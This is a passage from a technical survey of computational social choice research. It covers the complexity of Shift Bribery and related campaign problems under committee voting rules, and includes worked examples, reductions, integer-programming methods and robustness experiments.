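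A campaign can disturb this order by moving p above candidates who are closer to the voter's favourite. The other candidates stay in order, and *Near-Tight Algorithms for the Chamberlin-Courant and Thiele Voting Rules* (2022) gives a polynomial-time algorithm for elections in which only a few known candidates break the pattern. It tries every combination of these candidates as members and fills the remaining seats with the single-peaked method. When p is the only exception, it finds the best committee with p and the best one without p, which a campaigner needs to compare after each planned shift. The algorithm stays polynomial only if the number of exceptions grows no faster than about the logarithm of the election's size. If the exponential time hypothesis holds, no polynomial-time algorithm exists for faster growth.

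Finding the winning committee can remain hard even when voters' rankings are partly random. *Beyond the Worst Case* (2022) considers a model in which an adversary chooses a probability distribution for each voter, who then draws a ranking from it. For a broad class of such distributions, the winners under the exact rule remain hard to compute unless NP = ZPP, where ZPP is the class of problems that randomised algorithms can solve without error in polynomial time on average. This is stronger evidence of difficulty than a single contrived election, but the adversary still chooses the distributions, so the result does not describe a typical electorate.

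In 2017, Bredereck and colleagues measured how easily committees change in simulated elections with 50 voters, ten candidates and three seats. They drew the rankings from three artificial models and a survey of sushi preferences, with 200 elections for each combination of source and rule. They then swapped randomly chosen pairs of adjacent candidates in the rankings until the committee changed. On average, k-Borda committees took the most swaps to change, and committees under the exact Borda version of Chamberlin–Courant took fewer. A campaigner may therefore often find a cheap way to change a Chamberlin–Courant committee, although random swaps do not show how often the change would benefit a particular candidate.

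No published experiment appears to measure how often extra support makes a candidate lose a seat under the greedy rules. If a campaign makes very few shifts, its manager can avoid this risk by rerunning the greedy count for every possible plan. With 1,000 voters, there are about 500,000 ways to make two unit shifts, and a computer can check them all within minutes if each count takes a million steps. With five shifts, there are more than 8 × 10¹² plans, and checking them would take the same computer centuries.

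## Elections with few candidates or few voters

The hardness proofs so far turn networks and lists of teams into elections with many candidates and many voters. Real elections often have few candidates or few voters. A presidential election has millions of voters but a handful of candidates. When a service merges the results of five search engines, the engines are the voters and the results are the candidates, so there are five voters and thousands of candidates.

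### Counting voters by ranking

Suppose 1,000 voters rank three candidates, and every unit shift costs 1:

- 400 voters: a, b, p
- 300 voters: b, a, p
- 300 voters: p, a, b

The Borda scores are 1,400 for a, 1,000 for b and 600 for p. Voters with the same ranking and the same prices are interchangeable, so four numbers describe a campaign. Let x₁ and x₂ be the numbers of voters in the first group with whom p moves up one place and two places, and let y₁ and y₂ be the same for the second group. To win, p has to close both gaps:

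x₁ + 3x₂ + 2y₁ + 3y₂ ≥ 800 (to catch a)

2x₁ + 3x₂ + y₁ + 3y₂ ≥ 400 (to catch b)

The cost is x₁ + 2x₂ + y₁ + 2y₂. The cheapest campaign costs 434 and moves p up one place with all 300 voters in the second group and two places with 67 voters in the first. With ten million voters, the numbers on the right would be larger, but there would still be only four unknowns.

Bredereck and colleagues, in their 2016 study of committees, use a program of this kind for any number of candidates. For each pair of rankings i and j, the unknown x(i, j) is the number of voters who start with ranking i and end with ranking j. The conditions are:

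1. For each ranking i, the numbers x(i, j) add up to the number of voters who start with i.
2. The sum of x(i, j) × cost(i, j) over all pairs is at most the budget B. Here cost(i, j) is the number of unit shifts that turn i into j, or B + 1 if moving p up cannot do it.
3. In the final rankings, p wins a seat.

The third condition must be linear, which is difficult for a committee because up to k − 1 rivals may stay ahead of p. An outer loop therefore tries every committee containing p and solves a separate program for each. Under k-Borda, the program requires p to have at least as many points as every candidate outside the chosen committee. Under the exact Chamberlin–Courant rules, it requires the chosen committee to score at least as much as every other committee. Each final ranking gives each committee a fixed number of points, so these conditions are linear too.

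For the greedy rules, the loop also tries every order in which the members could join. In each round, the program requires the chosen member to raise the committee's score at least as much as any other candidate would. With five candidates and three seats, six committees contain p and each can form in six orders, so the computer solves 36 programs.

In 1983, Lenstra proved that finding whole numbers that satisfy a list of linear conditions is fixed-parameter tractable in the number of unknowns. Here the number of unknowns and the number of programs to solve depend only on the number of candidates, so Shift Bribery at unit prices is fixed-parameter tractable in the number of candidates for k-Borda and for all the Chamberlin–Courant rules in the study, exact and greedy. This holds for the exact rules even though checking whether p already has a seat is NP-hard under them, because m candidates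 form fewer than 2ᵐ committees. SNTV and Bloc are easy with any number of candidates.

The programs grow quickly with the number of candidates. Four candidates have 24 possible rankings, which gives 24 × 24 = 576 transfer unknowns. Five candidates have 120 rankings and 14,400 unknowns. Most of these unknowns must be zero, because p can only move up and the other candidates keep their order. Dropping the zero unknowns leaves 60 for four candidates and 360 for five.

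The guarantee is still useless in practice. The best-known version of Lenstra's method takes about q^(2.5q) steps for q unknowns, which is more than 10²⁶⁶ when q = 60. Commercial solvers, however, often handle programs with thousands of unknowns. For example, Bredereck and colleagues pointed out in 2014 that integer programming finds the Kemeny ranking, the one that disagrees least with the voters, much faster in practice than a direct algorithm with a better theoretical guarantee.

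### When every voter has their own price

The program treats voters with the same ranking as interchangeable, which fails if they charge different prices. In 2014, Bredereck and colleagues listed this case as an open problem. Dorn and Schlotter's earlier algorithm seemed to cover it, but its proof assumed that all voters have the same prices.

Flat fees are the easier case, because for each ranking the only choice is how many voters to pay, starting with the cheapest. Suppose four voters with the same ranking charge 2, 2, 5 and 9. Paying x of them costs 0, 2, 4, 9 or 18. This cost rises faster and faster, so three linear conditions describe it:

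y ≥ 2x, y ≥ 5x − 6 and y ≥ 9x − 18

The cost y may be a fraction, and Lenstra's method slows down only with the number of integer unknowns. *Mixed Integer Programming with Convex/Concave Constraints* (Bredereck, Faliszewski and colleagues, 2017) develops this technique for bribery and many other problems. The technique also covers sortable prices, and the resulting programs can go straight into standard solvers.

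Knop, Koutecký and Mnich (2018), in *Voting and Bribing in Single-Exponential Time*, removed the restriction on prices for Borda, Maximin and Copeland. Their program has a separate block of unknowns for each voter, which describes how that voter's ranking changes, at that voter's own prices. Only a few conditions, such as "p has at least as many points as a", connect the blocks. Algorithms for such programs take time exponential in the size of a block but polynomial in the number of blocks.

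The running time is 2^O(m⁶ log m) times a polynomial in the input size, whereas earlier methods needed double-exponential time, 2^(2^O(m)). The new bound grows more slowly, but even if the hidden constant were 1, it would be 2⁸¹⁹² for m = 4 candidates.

These results are for single-winner rules. Bredereck and colleagues conjectured that the same tools extend their committee results to all prices. The conjecture seems to hold for k-Borda, because once the outer loop has fixed a committee, p only has to catch up with the candidates outside it, as in a single-winner election. The Chamberlin–Courant rules need one connecting condition for every other committee, but the number of these conditions still depends only on m.

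With weighted votes, finding the cheapest campaign is NP-hard even under Plurality with two candidates. Suppose every voter prefers a to p and charges their own weight to switch. If the weights add up to 200 and the budget is 100, p can tie only if some group of voters has a total weight of exactly 100. Deciding whether such a group exists is the Partition problem, which is NP-hard.

### Electorates of divisible voters

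In the three-candidate election, the campaign would cost 433⅓ if the campaigner could pay a third of a voter. With the same proportions of voters, the cheapest campaign that pays only whole voters costs 5 for ten voters, 44 for a hundred and 434 for a thousand. Each costs two-thirds of a unit more than the fractional campaign for the same number of voters, so the difference per voter becomes negligible as the number of voters grows.

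*Continuous Computational Social Choice* (Koutecký, Melissinos and colleagues, 2026) studies Shift Bribery and Swap Bribery in the limit of infinitely many tiny voters, divided into groups whose members share the same ranking and prices. In this setting, the cheapest Shift Bribery campaign can be found in polynomial time under every scoring rule, at any prices and with any number of candidates. This includes Borda, for which the problem is NP-hard with ordinary voters.

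When voters are divisible, the problem becomes a small linear program. Moving p up can turn a group's ranking into at most m different rankings, so a program with g groups has at most g × m unknowns.

The same method works if p must at least tie with every rival head to head. It also works for the Bucklin rule, with one program for each possible final round. The paper has to change the Bucklin rule slightly, so that exactly half the voters count as a majority. Suppose half the electorate ranks p, b, a and the other half ranks a, b, p. Under the usual rule, p wins by moving to the top for any fraction of the second half, however small, so there is no cheapest campaign.

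The method does not fit Copeland because the elections that p wins fall into exponentially many separate cases, each needing its own program. The complexity for Copeland in this model is open. Koutecký and colleagues do not study committees, but their approach extends to k-Borda when the number of seats is fixed, with one program for each set of k − 1 rivals who may stay ahead of p.

Swap Bribery under Borda remains NP-hard with divisible voters and general swap prices, even if only one group accepts payment.

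Koutecký and colleagues mostly leave the consequences for large real electorates to future work. For Borda, rounding a solution of the linear program gives a strong guarantee. A corner solution has at most g + m − 1 nonzero unknowns, so p moves a single distance in nearly every group. If a group is split between several distances, the campaigner can round the numbers of voters down and move p the longest of these distances for the voters left over. At most m − 1 voters are left over in the whole election, and moving p further never hurts under Borda.

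The campaign's cost therefore exceeds the minimum by at most m − 1 times the highest price. With ten candidates and a highest price of 100, the excess is at most 900, however many voters there are. The argument still works if every voter has different prices, since each voter can count as a group of one. So the NP-hardness of Shift Bribery under Borda hardly matters to a campaign with few candidates and many voters.

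### Few voters: choosing whom to pay

With few voters, a computer can try every subset of voters to pay. Twenty voters have about a million subsets. This search solves the problem when each voter charges a flat fee for any shift and the rule is candidate-monotone, meaning that moving p up in a vote never makes p lose. The campaigner can then move p to the top of every paid vote, so each subset needs only one recount.

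Recounts are also feasible under the exact Chamberlin–Courant rules when there are few voters. A committee divides the voters into groups, one for each representative, so a computer can try every division and find the best representative for each group. Ten voters can be divided in 115,975 ways.

Under the approval versions, as with a single winner, the only useful purchase from a voter moves p exactly to the lowest approved position. Trying every subset of voters therefore works at any prices, even for the greedy rules, which are not candidate-monotone. This doesn't conflict with the proof that these greedy rules are hard for campaigns with few unit shifts, because the number of voters in that proof grows with the number of skills to cover.

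### Few voters under Borda: choosing how far to move

At unit prices, a campaigner in a Borda election also has to decide how far to move the preferred candidate p in each vote, which gives up to mⁿ plans for m candidates and n voters. Bredereck and colleagues proved in 2016 that the problem is W[1]-hard in the number of voters, which settled an open question.

The reduction is from Multicolored Independent Set, which asks whether a delegation can include one person from each of h departments so that no two members have quarrelled. Suppose Eva and Finn make up one department, and Gina and Hugo the other. Eva has quarrelled with Gina and Hugo, and Finn has quarrelled with Gina. The only possible delegation is Finn and Hugo.

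Every person and every quarrel becomes a rival of p. Each department has a list in which each person is followed by their quarrels, with fillers added so that everyone is followed by the same number of entries:

- Department 1: Eva, Eva–Gina, Eva–Hugo, Finn, Finn–Gina, filler
- Department 2: Gina, Eva–Gina, Finn–Gina, Hugo, Eva–Hugo, filler

For each department, one voter ranks the department's list directly above p, and another ranks it in reverse order directly above p. The budget allows eight unit shifts, and p starts nine points behind every person and every quarrel. Eight shifts gain p only eight points, so every person and every quarrel must lose at least one point for p to win.

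p passes the entries from the end of the list in one vote and from the beginning in the other. To pass both people in a list, p can leave out at most two neighbouring entries, so it must pass the other four. The budget therefore allows exactly four shifts per department, and the two entries left out are always those that follow one person. Leaving out a person's entries means choosing that person for the delegation.

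| Delegation | Left out of list 1 | Left out of list 2 | Quarrel that p never passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eva, Gina | Eva–Gina, Eva–Hugo | Eva–Gina, Finn–Gina | Eva–Gina |
| Eva, Hugo | Eva–Gina, Eva–Hugo | Eva–Hugo, filler | Eva–Hugo |
| Finn, Gina | Finn–Gina, filler | Eva–Gina, Finn–Gina | Finn–Gina |
| Finn, Hugo | Finn–Gina, filler | Eva–Hugo, filler | None |

Each quarrel appears in two lists, so p fails to pass it only if the delegation includes both people involved. The campaign succeeds exactly when no two members of the delegation have quarrelled.

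Each department needs two more voters to even out the scores, and the election needs two final voters to set p's starting deficit. In all these added votes, p cannot reach any person or quarrel within the budget. The election has 4h + 2 voters, which is ten in this example and 42 for ten departments, however many people work in them. A fixed-parameter algorithm for the number of voters would therefore find delegations in fixed-parameter time, which would contradict the usual assumptions. Choosing a delegation is also NP-hard and the construction takes polynomial time, so this is another proof that finding the cheapest Borda campaign is NP-hard at unit prices.

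With one seat, k-Borda and both Borda versions of Chamberlin–Courant are the same as Borda, so Shift Bribery is also W[1]-hard for them when parameterized by the number of voters. Bredereck and colleagues had already proved the same hardness for Copeland in their study of prices. Their proof also uses two opposed rankings per group, but p has to pass a rival in four votes to beat it, so the longer moves must overlap instead of leaving a gap.

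### Getting close with few voters

In the delegation example, any nine shifts bring p up to the rivals' starting score, so only the last unit of cost is hard to save. With few voters, a campaigner can get within any chosen margin ε of the minimum even at arbitrary prices. The method, from the same study of prices, has three steps:

1. Guess the largest single payment, P, in the cheapest campaign. It is one of at most n × (m − 1) prices.
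2. Round every price up to a multiple of εP/n, and ignore any price above P.
3. Try every way of giving each voter a rounded sum, move p as far as each sum allows, and keep the cheapest plan that wins.

Rounding adds at most εP/n per voter, or εP in total, and P is at most the cost of the cheapest campaign. With five voters and a margin of 10%, there are 51 possible sums for each voter and about 345 million combinations for each guess. With 10,000 candidates, the computer checks about 1.7 × 10¹³ plans, compared with 10²⁰ if it tried every distance. With only 100 candidates, trying every distance is faster.

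The third step may move p further than the cheapest campaign does, so the rule must be candidate-monotone. The study of prices stated both this result and the subset method for flat fees for any rule whose winners are easy to compute. The 2016 study of committees added the monotonicity condition, without which the argument fails for rules such as instant-runoff voting.

For Copeland, and for k-Borda with arbitrary prices and many seats, no known polynomial-time method gives nearly as good a guarantee.

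| Rule | Few candidates | Few voters, flat fees | Few voters, unit prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borda, Maximin, Copeland | Tractable at any prices | Tractable | W[1]-hard, but any margin is possible |
| k-Borda, exact Borda Chamberlin–Courant | Tractable at unit prices | Tractable | W[1]-hard, but any margin is possible |
| Exact and greedy approval Chamberlin–Courant | Tractable at unit prices | Tractable | Tractable |
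| Greedy Borda Chamberlin–Courant | Tractable at unit prices | Trying subsets is not enough | W[1]-hard, and the scheme fails |

With few unit shifts, Shift Bribery is fixed-parameter tractable for Borda but not for k-Borda. With few candidates or few voters, the results for the two rules differ only in the prices that the proofs for few candidates cover, and this difference is probably due more to the proofs than to the problems.

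### Why greedy Borda committees are worse

Bredereck and colleagues proved that Shift Bribery is hard to approximate for the greedy Borda version of Chamberlin–Courant when votes are weighted. Even at unit prices, no fixed-parameter algorithm with the number of voters as the parameter can guarantee a cost within any constant factor of the minimum, unless W[1] = FPT (the class of fixed-parameter tractable problems).

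The proof starts from the problem of choosing one person from each of h groups so that all of them know one another. People and links between them become candidates, and the greedy count fills the seats in this order:

1. As in the proof for few unit shifts, a candidate called b always takes the first seat.
2. One person from each group wins a seat. Two voters rank the group's members above p in opposite orders. By passing everyone except one person, p takes a point from all the others, so that person wins.
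3. For each pair of groups, one link between them wins a seat, and the campaign chooses it in the same way.
4. The last seat goes to p or to a rival, r.

Two more voters for each group decide the last seat. Both rank p first, followed by the group's members, each with their links directly below, but they list the members in opposite orders. Each voter gives p one point for every place between p and the highest-ranked member of the committee. If an elected link involves someone who is not on the committee, one of the two voters ranks that link above the group's elected member. Then p loses at least one point, and r wins the seat. So p succeeds only if every elected link connects two elected people, meaning that the chosen people all know one another.

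A larger budget does not help, because each group still elects one person and each pair of groups one link. In the other votes, long rows of filler candidates keep p from reaching any useful position, even with many times the minimum budget.

The voters who decide the links need large weights because the two extra voters for each group also give the links points, which differ from link to link. With unweighted votes, a single shift would be too small to outweigh these differences. Bredereck and colleagues conjecture that the result also holds without weights. They concede that it is awkward to count voters when votes are weighted, since one voter can have the weight of thousands, but their algorithms for few voters also work with weights.

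## Other goals, other campaign actions and other kinds of committee

In every campaign so far, the campaigner pays voters one at a time to move p up in their rankings. A campaigner may instead have a different goal or only be able to reach voters in groups, or the committee may be elected from ballots without rankings. Each of these changes can make an easy problem hard or a hard one easy, often for reasons other than the number of seats.

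### Stopping a candidate

Kaczmarczyk and Faliszewski (2018), in *Algorithms for Destructive Shift Bribery*, study a campaign against a candidate d. The campaigner pays voters to move d down, and succeeds if d no longer wins alone. Suppose four voters rank four candidates:

- Voter 1: b, a, c, d
- Voter 2: d, b, a, c
- Voter 3: d, c, a, b
- Voter 4: d, a, b, c

Candidate d has nine Borda points, a and b have six each, and c has three. Moving d down two places in voter 4's ranking leaves d, a and b tied on seven. A single one-place shift would leave d on eight points and everyone else on at most seven, so with unit prices the cheapest campaign costs 2.

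To make p win under Borda, a campaigner has to bring p level with every rival, which is NP-hard. To stop d, it is enough if one rival catches up. The algorithm therefore tries each rival c in turn and looks for the cheapest way to close the gap between d and c. Moving d down ℓ places closes the gap by ℓ points, plus one more if d passes c on the way. Let f(i, g) be the lowest cost of closing the gap by at least g points in the first i votes. Then

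f(i, g) = the minimum over ℓ of f(i − 1, g − ℓ − aᵢ(ℓ)) + ρᵢ(ℓ)

where ρᵢ(ℓ) is voter i's price for moving d down ℓ places, and aᵢ(ℓ) is 1 if d passes c and 0 otherwise. The table ignores all the other candidates, because it does no harm if some of them overtake d too. With a thousand voters and ten candidates, the gap is at most 9,000 points, and the algorithm takes less than a billion steps.

The same method works for every scoring rule, unless both the points and the prices are very large. For the Bucklin rule, the algorithm tries every rival and every round in which the count could end.

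Electing p under Maximin is also NP-hard. For a campaign against d, the algorithm tracks a candidate w, who must end with at least as many points as d, and a candidate t, the opponent against whom d ends up with the fewest votes. Moving d leaves all contests between other candidates unchanged, so the program only records how often d drops below w and how often below t. In the earlier election with seven voters, a has a Maximin score of five. Moving a below b in two of the three votes that rank a, b, p leaves a with three votes against b, while b has four against a. This campaign removes a with two unit shifts, whereas p needs three to tie for first place.

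The problem remains NP-hard under Copeland. Whether d loses a point by dropping below a rival depends on how many other voters also move d below that rival, so the campaigner has to keep track of every rival d passes. Kaczmarczyk and Faliszewski prove hardness with a reduction from Clique. To look for three people who all know one another, they turn each link in the network into a voter who ranks d first, then the two linked people, then a candidate for the link itself. Candidate d beats each link's candidate by one vote and each person by three, and leads the runner-up by six points. The budget is nine unit shifts, enough to move d down three places in three votes. These shifts always make d lose to three links' candidates. To lose to three people as well, d has to drop below each of them twice, so the three links must form a triangle.

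These algorithms are for a single winner. To keep d out of a committee of k under k-Borda, k rivals have to catch up with d, and the campaigner must again choose which rivals. For a fixed number of seats, a table could track the k score gaps between d and these rivals and still have polynomial size. But with three seats, a thousand voters and ten candidates, it could have more than 10¹¹ entries for each voter and each group of three rivals.

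### Actions that reach many voters

A television advertisement reaches thousands of people and annoys some of them. *Large-Scale Election Campaigns* (Bredereck, Faliszewski et al., 2016) models this as Combinatorial Shift Bribery, in which each campaign action can move p up in some voters' rankings and down in others.

An action that moves the preferred candidate p down in some votes can still be worth buying. Suppose three voters rank the candidates c, b, p, a, then b, a, c, p, then p, a, b, c. Under Borda, b has six points and the other three have four each. The first action moves p up one place with voter 1 and down one place with voter 3. The second moves p up one place with voter 2. Neither action alone makes p a winner, but together they leave a, b and p tied on five points.

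In the most general version, the problem is NP-hard even with two candidates, five voters and an unlimited budget. Two of the voters prefer p at the start, and every action shifts them by the same amount in opposite directions, so p keeps both votes only if the chosen amounts add up to exactly zero. Finding such a combination of large numbers is NP-hard.

The problem stays hard when no action does any harm and each action moves p up by at most one place. Suppose ten voters prefer d to p, and the campaign can reach only five of them. One advertisement persuades voters 1, 2 and 5, a second persuades voters 2 and 3, and a third persuades voters 3 and 4. To tie, p needs all five, so the campaign must buy the first and third. In general, the cheapest campaign is the smallest collection of advertisements that together persuade every reachable voter, and finding it is the Set Cover problem. With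 two candidates, all the usual rules elect the majority's choice, so this applies to both Plurality and Borda.

If advertisements can also do harm, a larger budget may not help. Suppose each of the five persuadable voters is replaced by three people who react alike. Suppose there are also three supporters of p, each of whom deserts p if the campaign runs one particular advertisement, and 14 voters who always prefer d. Then p needs 16 of the 32 votes for a tie.

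| Advertisements | Persuaded voters | Remaining original supporters | Votes for p |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| First and second | 12 | 1 | 13 |
| First and third | 15 | 1 | 16 |
| All three | 15 | 0 | 15 |

Only one campaign succeeds, and adding the third advertisement makes it fail. Bredereck and colleagues use this construction to show that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee any approximation ratio unless P = NP. The greedy Chamberlin–Courant rules have a similar defect, but here it appears with two candidates and one winner. The result holds even if every action gains one voter and loses another.

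Without harmful actions, a campaigner can safely overspend, and approximation becomes possible again. If each action moves p up by one place in at most z voters' rankings, the campaigner can treat it as z separate purchases and use the standard algorithms. The campaign then costs at most z times the minimum under Plurality and 2z times the minimum under Borda.

When every action reaches exactly two voters, the approximation factor for Borda falls to 2. The two-stage method for Borda only requires a way to gain as many points for p as possible with a given number of actions. We can draw each voter as a dot and each action as a line between two dots. The task is then to choose as many lines as the budget allows, without using more lines at any dot than there are places above p in that voter's ranking. This is a matching problem with a fast algorithm.

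Some campaigns reach a group of consecutive voters, such as the residents of one stretch of a street. Finding the cheapest campaign is still NP-hard in that case, but if the length of the stretch is fixed, a polynomial-time algorithm can find a campaign that costs at most twice the minimum.

Under Plurality, the problem is fixed-parameter tractable in the number of voters if each action has a limited effect on any one voter. The algorithm tries every set of voters who might end up ranking p first and uses an integer program to find how many actions of each type the campaign needs. Under Borda, the problem is W[1]-hard for the same parameter and impossible to approximate, even with an unlimited budget.

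### Voters who influence one another

Paying one voter can also shift others. In the social-network model of Hota and colleagues, the problem remains NP-complete for two candidates even if everybody influences everybody else, provided that some links are stronger than others. In the proof, friends pass on a full shift and strangers pass on 1/(2k) of one. A budget of k therefore moves a voter who is a stranger to everyone bribed by at most half a place, which is not enough to change the vote.

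If all links are equally strong, every voter moves p up by the same total, whoever receives the money, so the campaigner needs to pay only the voter who charges least per place. Suppose five voters rank p one, two, three, four and four places below the top. Three shifts put p first with three of them, which is a majority. If the cheapest voter charges 2 per place, this costs 6.

With two candidates, the problem is also manageable when voters form separate communities in which everyone influences everyone else. Paying the cheapest member of a community wins over the whole group, so the campaigner only has to choose which groups to buy. Suppose an office has teams of four, three and two people, and their cheapest members charge 5, 3 and 2. To win five of the nine votes, the campaigner should buy the two smaller teams for 5. Filling in a table with one entry for each team and each possible amount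 of spending finds the best choice, and this is fast unless the budget is a very large number.

The problem is easier still in a strict hierarchy, where each person influences everyone below them. The campaigner pays the highest-ranking person who does not yet support p, and everyone further down then supports p too.

*Opinion Diffusion and Campaigning on Society Graphs* (2020) also combines Shift Bribery with opinions that spread. Its algorithm uses integer programming and would have the same complexity if the campaigner paid for swaps or whole votes. The spread of opinions probably matters more here than how the campaign prices its offers.

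### Committees elected from approval ballots

Approval ballots don't rank candidates, so a campaign can't move p up. It can only add an approval, remove one, or move one to another candidate on the same ballot. Faliszewski, Gawron and Kusek (2026), in *Robustness of Approval-Based Multiwinner Voting Rules*, ask how many changes of one kind it takes to alter the result at all, and how many committee members a single change can replace.

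The comparison covers seven rules, including the exact and greedy approval versions of Chamberlin–Courant. Approval voting elects the k candidates with the most approvals. Satisfaction approval voting splits one point per voter equally among the candidates that voter approves. Proportional approval voting (PAV), which also has a greedy version, gives a committee 1 point for a voter's first approved member, ½ for the second, ⅓ for the third and so on. Under Phragmén's rule, voters earn money at a steady rate, and a candidate joins the committee as soon as their supporters can together pay one unit.

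| Rule | Members that one added approval can replace | Finding the fewest changes that alter the result |
|---|---|---|
| Approval voting | 1 | Polynomial |
| Satisfaction approval voting | All k | Polynomial |
| Chamberlin–Courant, PAV | All k | NP-hard |
| Greedy Chamberlin–Courant, greedy PAV, Phragmén | All k | NP-complete |

Under approval voting, a change on one ballot affects the totals of at most two candidates. If the candidate in place k has more approvals than the candidate in place k + 1, the cheapest way to change the result by adding approvals is to give the latter enough to tie. In the earlier two-seat example, candidates a, b, c and p have 7, 5, 4 and 1 approvals. One more approval for c creates a tie with b, so the result is fragile, although p needs four more approvals to get a seat.

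Satisfaction approval voting also scores each candidate separately, but an extra approval reduces the share of that voter's point that everyone else on the ballot receives. Suppose there are three seats, one voter approves a₁, a₂ and a₃, and another approves b₁, b₂ and b₃. Each candidate has a third of a point, so any three can win. If the first voter also approves b₁, the three a candidates drop to a quarter each, and the only winning committee is b₁, b₂ and b₃. Moving an approval from one candidate to another keeps the shares the same size, so it can replace at most one committee member.

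The other rules can be even more sensitive, because they reward committees whose members have different supporters. Suppose that, with the same six candidates, nine voters each approve a different pair of one a and one b, and a tenth voter approves nobody. Each candidate has three approvals, and under Chamberlin–Courant both {a₁, a₂, a₃} and {b₁, b₂, b₃} satisfy all nine voters. If the tenth voter now approves a₁, the committee {a₁, a₂, a₃} satisfies ten. No other committee does, because any b candidate shares a supporter with a₁. Under approval voting, the same extra approval guarantees a seat only for a₁.

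This dependence between members also makes it hard to find the fewest changes needed, since there is no fixed gap in points to close. For the exact versions of Chamberlin–Courant and PAV, the problem may not be in NP, because checking whether the result has changed also seems to be hard.

Faliszewski and colleagues also study the probability that a given number of random changes leaves the result unchanged. For approval voting, a polynomial-time algorithm computes this probability exactly when the changes add or remove approvals. For satisfaction approval voting, the task is #P-hard, which means at least as hard as counting the solutions of any problem in NP. The paper is purely theoretical and omits the experiments from the two conference papers it builds on, so it gives no figures for how often a single ballot changes a real committee.

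### A majority for a group of parties

In a parliamentary election, a campaigner may care more about a coalition reaching half the seats than about one party. *Bribery for Coalitions in Parliamentary Elections* and *Coalition Tactics* let the campaigner move any coalition party up in a voter's ranking. Parties receive seats in proportion to their points, but a party below the entry threshold gets none.

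| Rule and campaign | No threshold | With a threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality, one party | Polynomial | Polynomial |
| Plurality, coalition | Polynomial | NP-hard |
| Borda, one party | Polynomial | NP-hard |
| Borda, coalition | Polynomial | NP-hard |

Without a threshold, shift bribery for a share of the seats is easy under Borda, even though it is NP-hard for electing a single Borda winner. A party that wants seats does not have to catch any particular rival. The total number of points is fixed, and a coalition gains one point each time one of its parties passes an outsider, whichever outsider it is. The campaigner therefore only has to find the cheapest way to buy a given number of shifts, which can be computed with a simple table. In the earlier three-voter election, p has 3 of the 18 Borda points. If the candidates were parties sharing out seats, any three unit shifts would raise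 p from a sixth of the seats to a third.

With a threshold, a campaign must again decide which parties to help. In an example from the 2025 paper, 100 voters choose among X, Y and Z under Plurality, and the coalition consists of X and Y. X has 35 votes, Y has 15 and Z has 50. Without a threshold, the coalition has exactly half the seats. With a threshold of 20%, Y gets none. Winning over a supporter of X costs 1, and winning over a supporter of Z costs 2.

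| Campaign | X | Y | Z | Coalition's share of seats | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35 | 15 | 50 | 41% | 0 |
| Eight voters move from Z to X | 43 | 15 | 42 | 51% | 16 |
| Five voters move from Z to Y | 35 | 20 | 45 | 55% | 10 |
| Five voters move from X to Y | 30 | 20 | 50 | 50% | 5 |

The cheapest campaign takes votes from the coalition's largest party. If the campaigner also wants X to keep at least 61% of the coalition's votes, the cheapest campaign moves three voters from X to Y and two from Z to Y, and costs 7.

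A computer can try every possibility when there are only three parties, but when many small parties are near the threshold, the campaigner must choose which partners to lift over it. Under Borda, even a campaign for a single party involves a similar choice, probably because pushing an opponent below the threshold removes all of that opponent's points.

### How easily random changes unseat a winner

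Votes can also change by accident. *On the Robustness of Winners* estimates the probability that a candidate wins after a given number of random swaps between neighbouring candidates. To calculate this probability exactly, we have to count the ways to make that many swaps and how many of them leave the candidate winning.

Under Borda, a campaign that stops d from winning is easier to find than one that elects p, but counting the campaigns that stop d can be harder. With the number of unit shifts as the parameter, counting the campaigns that elect p is fixed-parameter tractable, while counting those that stop d is #W[1]-hard, the counting counterpart of W[1]-hard. Any other candidate might catch up with d, and an algorithm that handles these candidates one by one would count a campaign twice if two of them caught up.

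For random swaps, exact counting is #P-hard even under Plurality, so the experiments use samples. They cover 800 artificial elections with ten candidates and 100 voters each. Some consist of random rankings, others of slightly altered copies of one ranking, and others place voters and candidates in a space where voters prefer nearer candidates. Each voter's ranking contains 45 pairs of candidates, so swaps could reverse up to 4,500 pairs per election. The researchers reversed 5% of them, then 10%, and so on up to 100%, and drew 500 altered elections at each step, leaving out elections that started with a tie. They recorded the first step at which the original winner won fewer than half of the altered elections.

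Under Borda, this most often happened at 45%, when the rankings were close to random. Under Plurality, the results varied much more, and many winners fell below half after far fewer swaps. A Plurality winner has the most first places to lose, and a rival whom many voters rank second can gain first places quickly.

The winner's lead was a poor predictor of when their chance of winning fell below half. Among Plurality elections with a lead of ten votes, this happened anywhere between 10% and 40%. In one election with a lead of only three votes, the winner stayed above half until 35%. Very large leads were more reliable, as every winner who led by more than about 25 votes stayed above half through at least the 20% step.

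In four other elections examined closely, reversing 1.25% of the pairs, or about one swap for every two voters, already gave another candidate a considerable share of the wins. In one of these, the candidate who started in seventh place under Plurality became the most likely winner once about 10% of the pairs had changed. That candidate had by far the highest Borda score, so many voters ranked the candidate near the top, and a few swaps were enough to move the candidate to first place in those votes.
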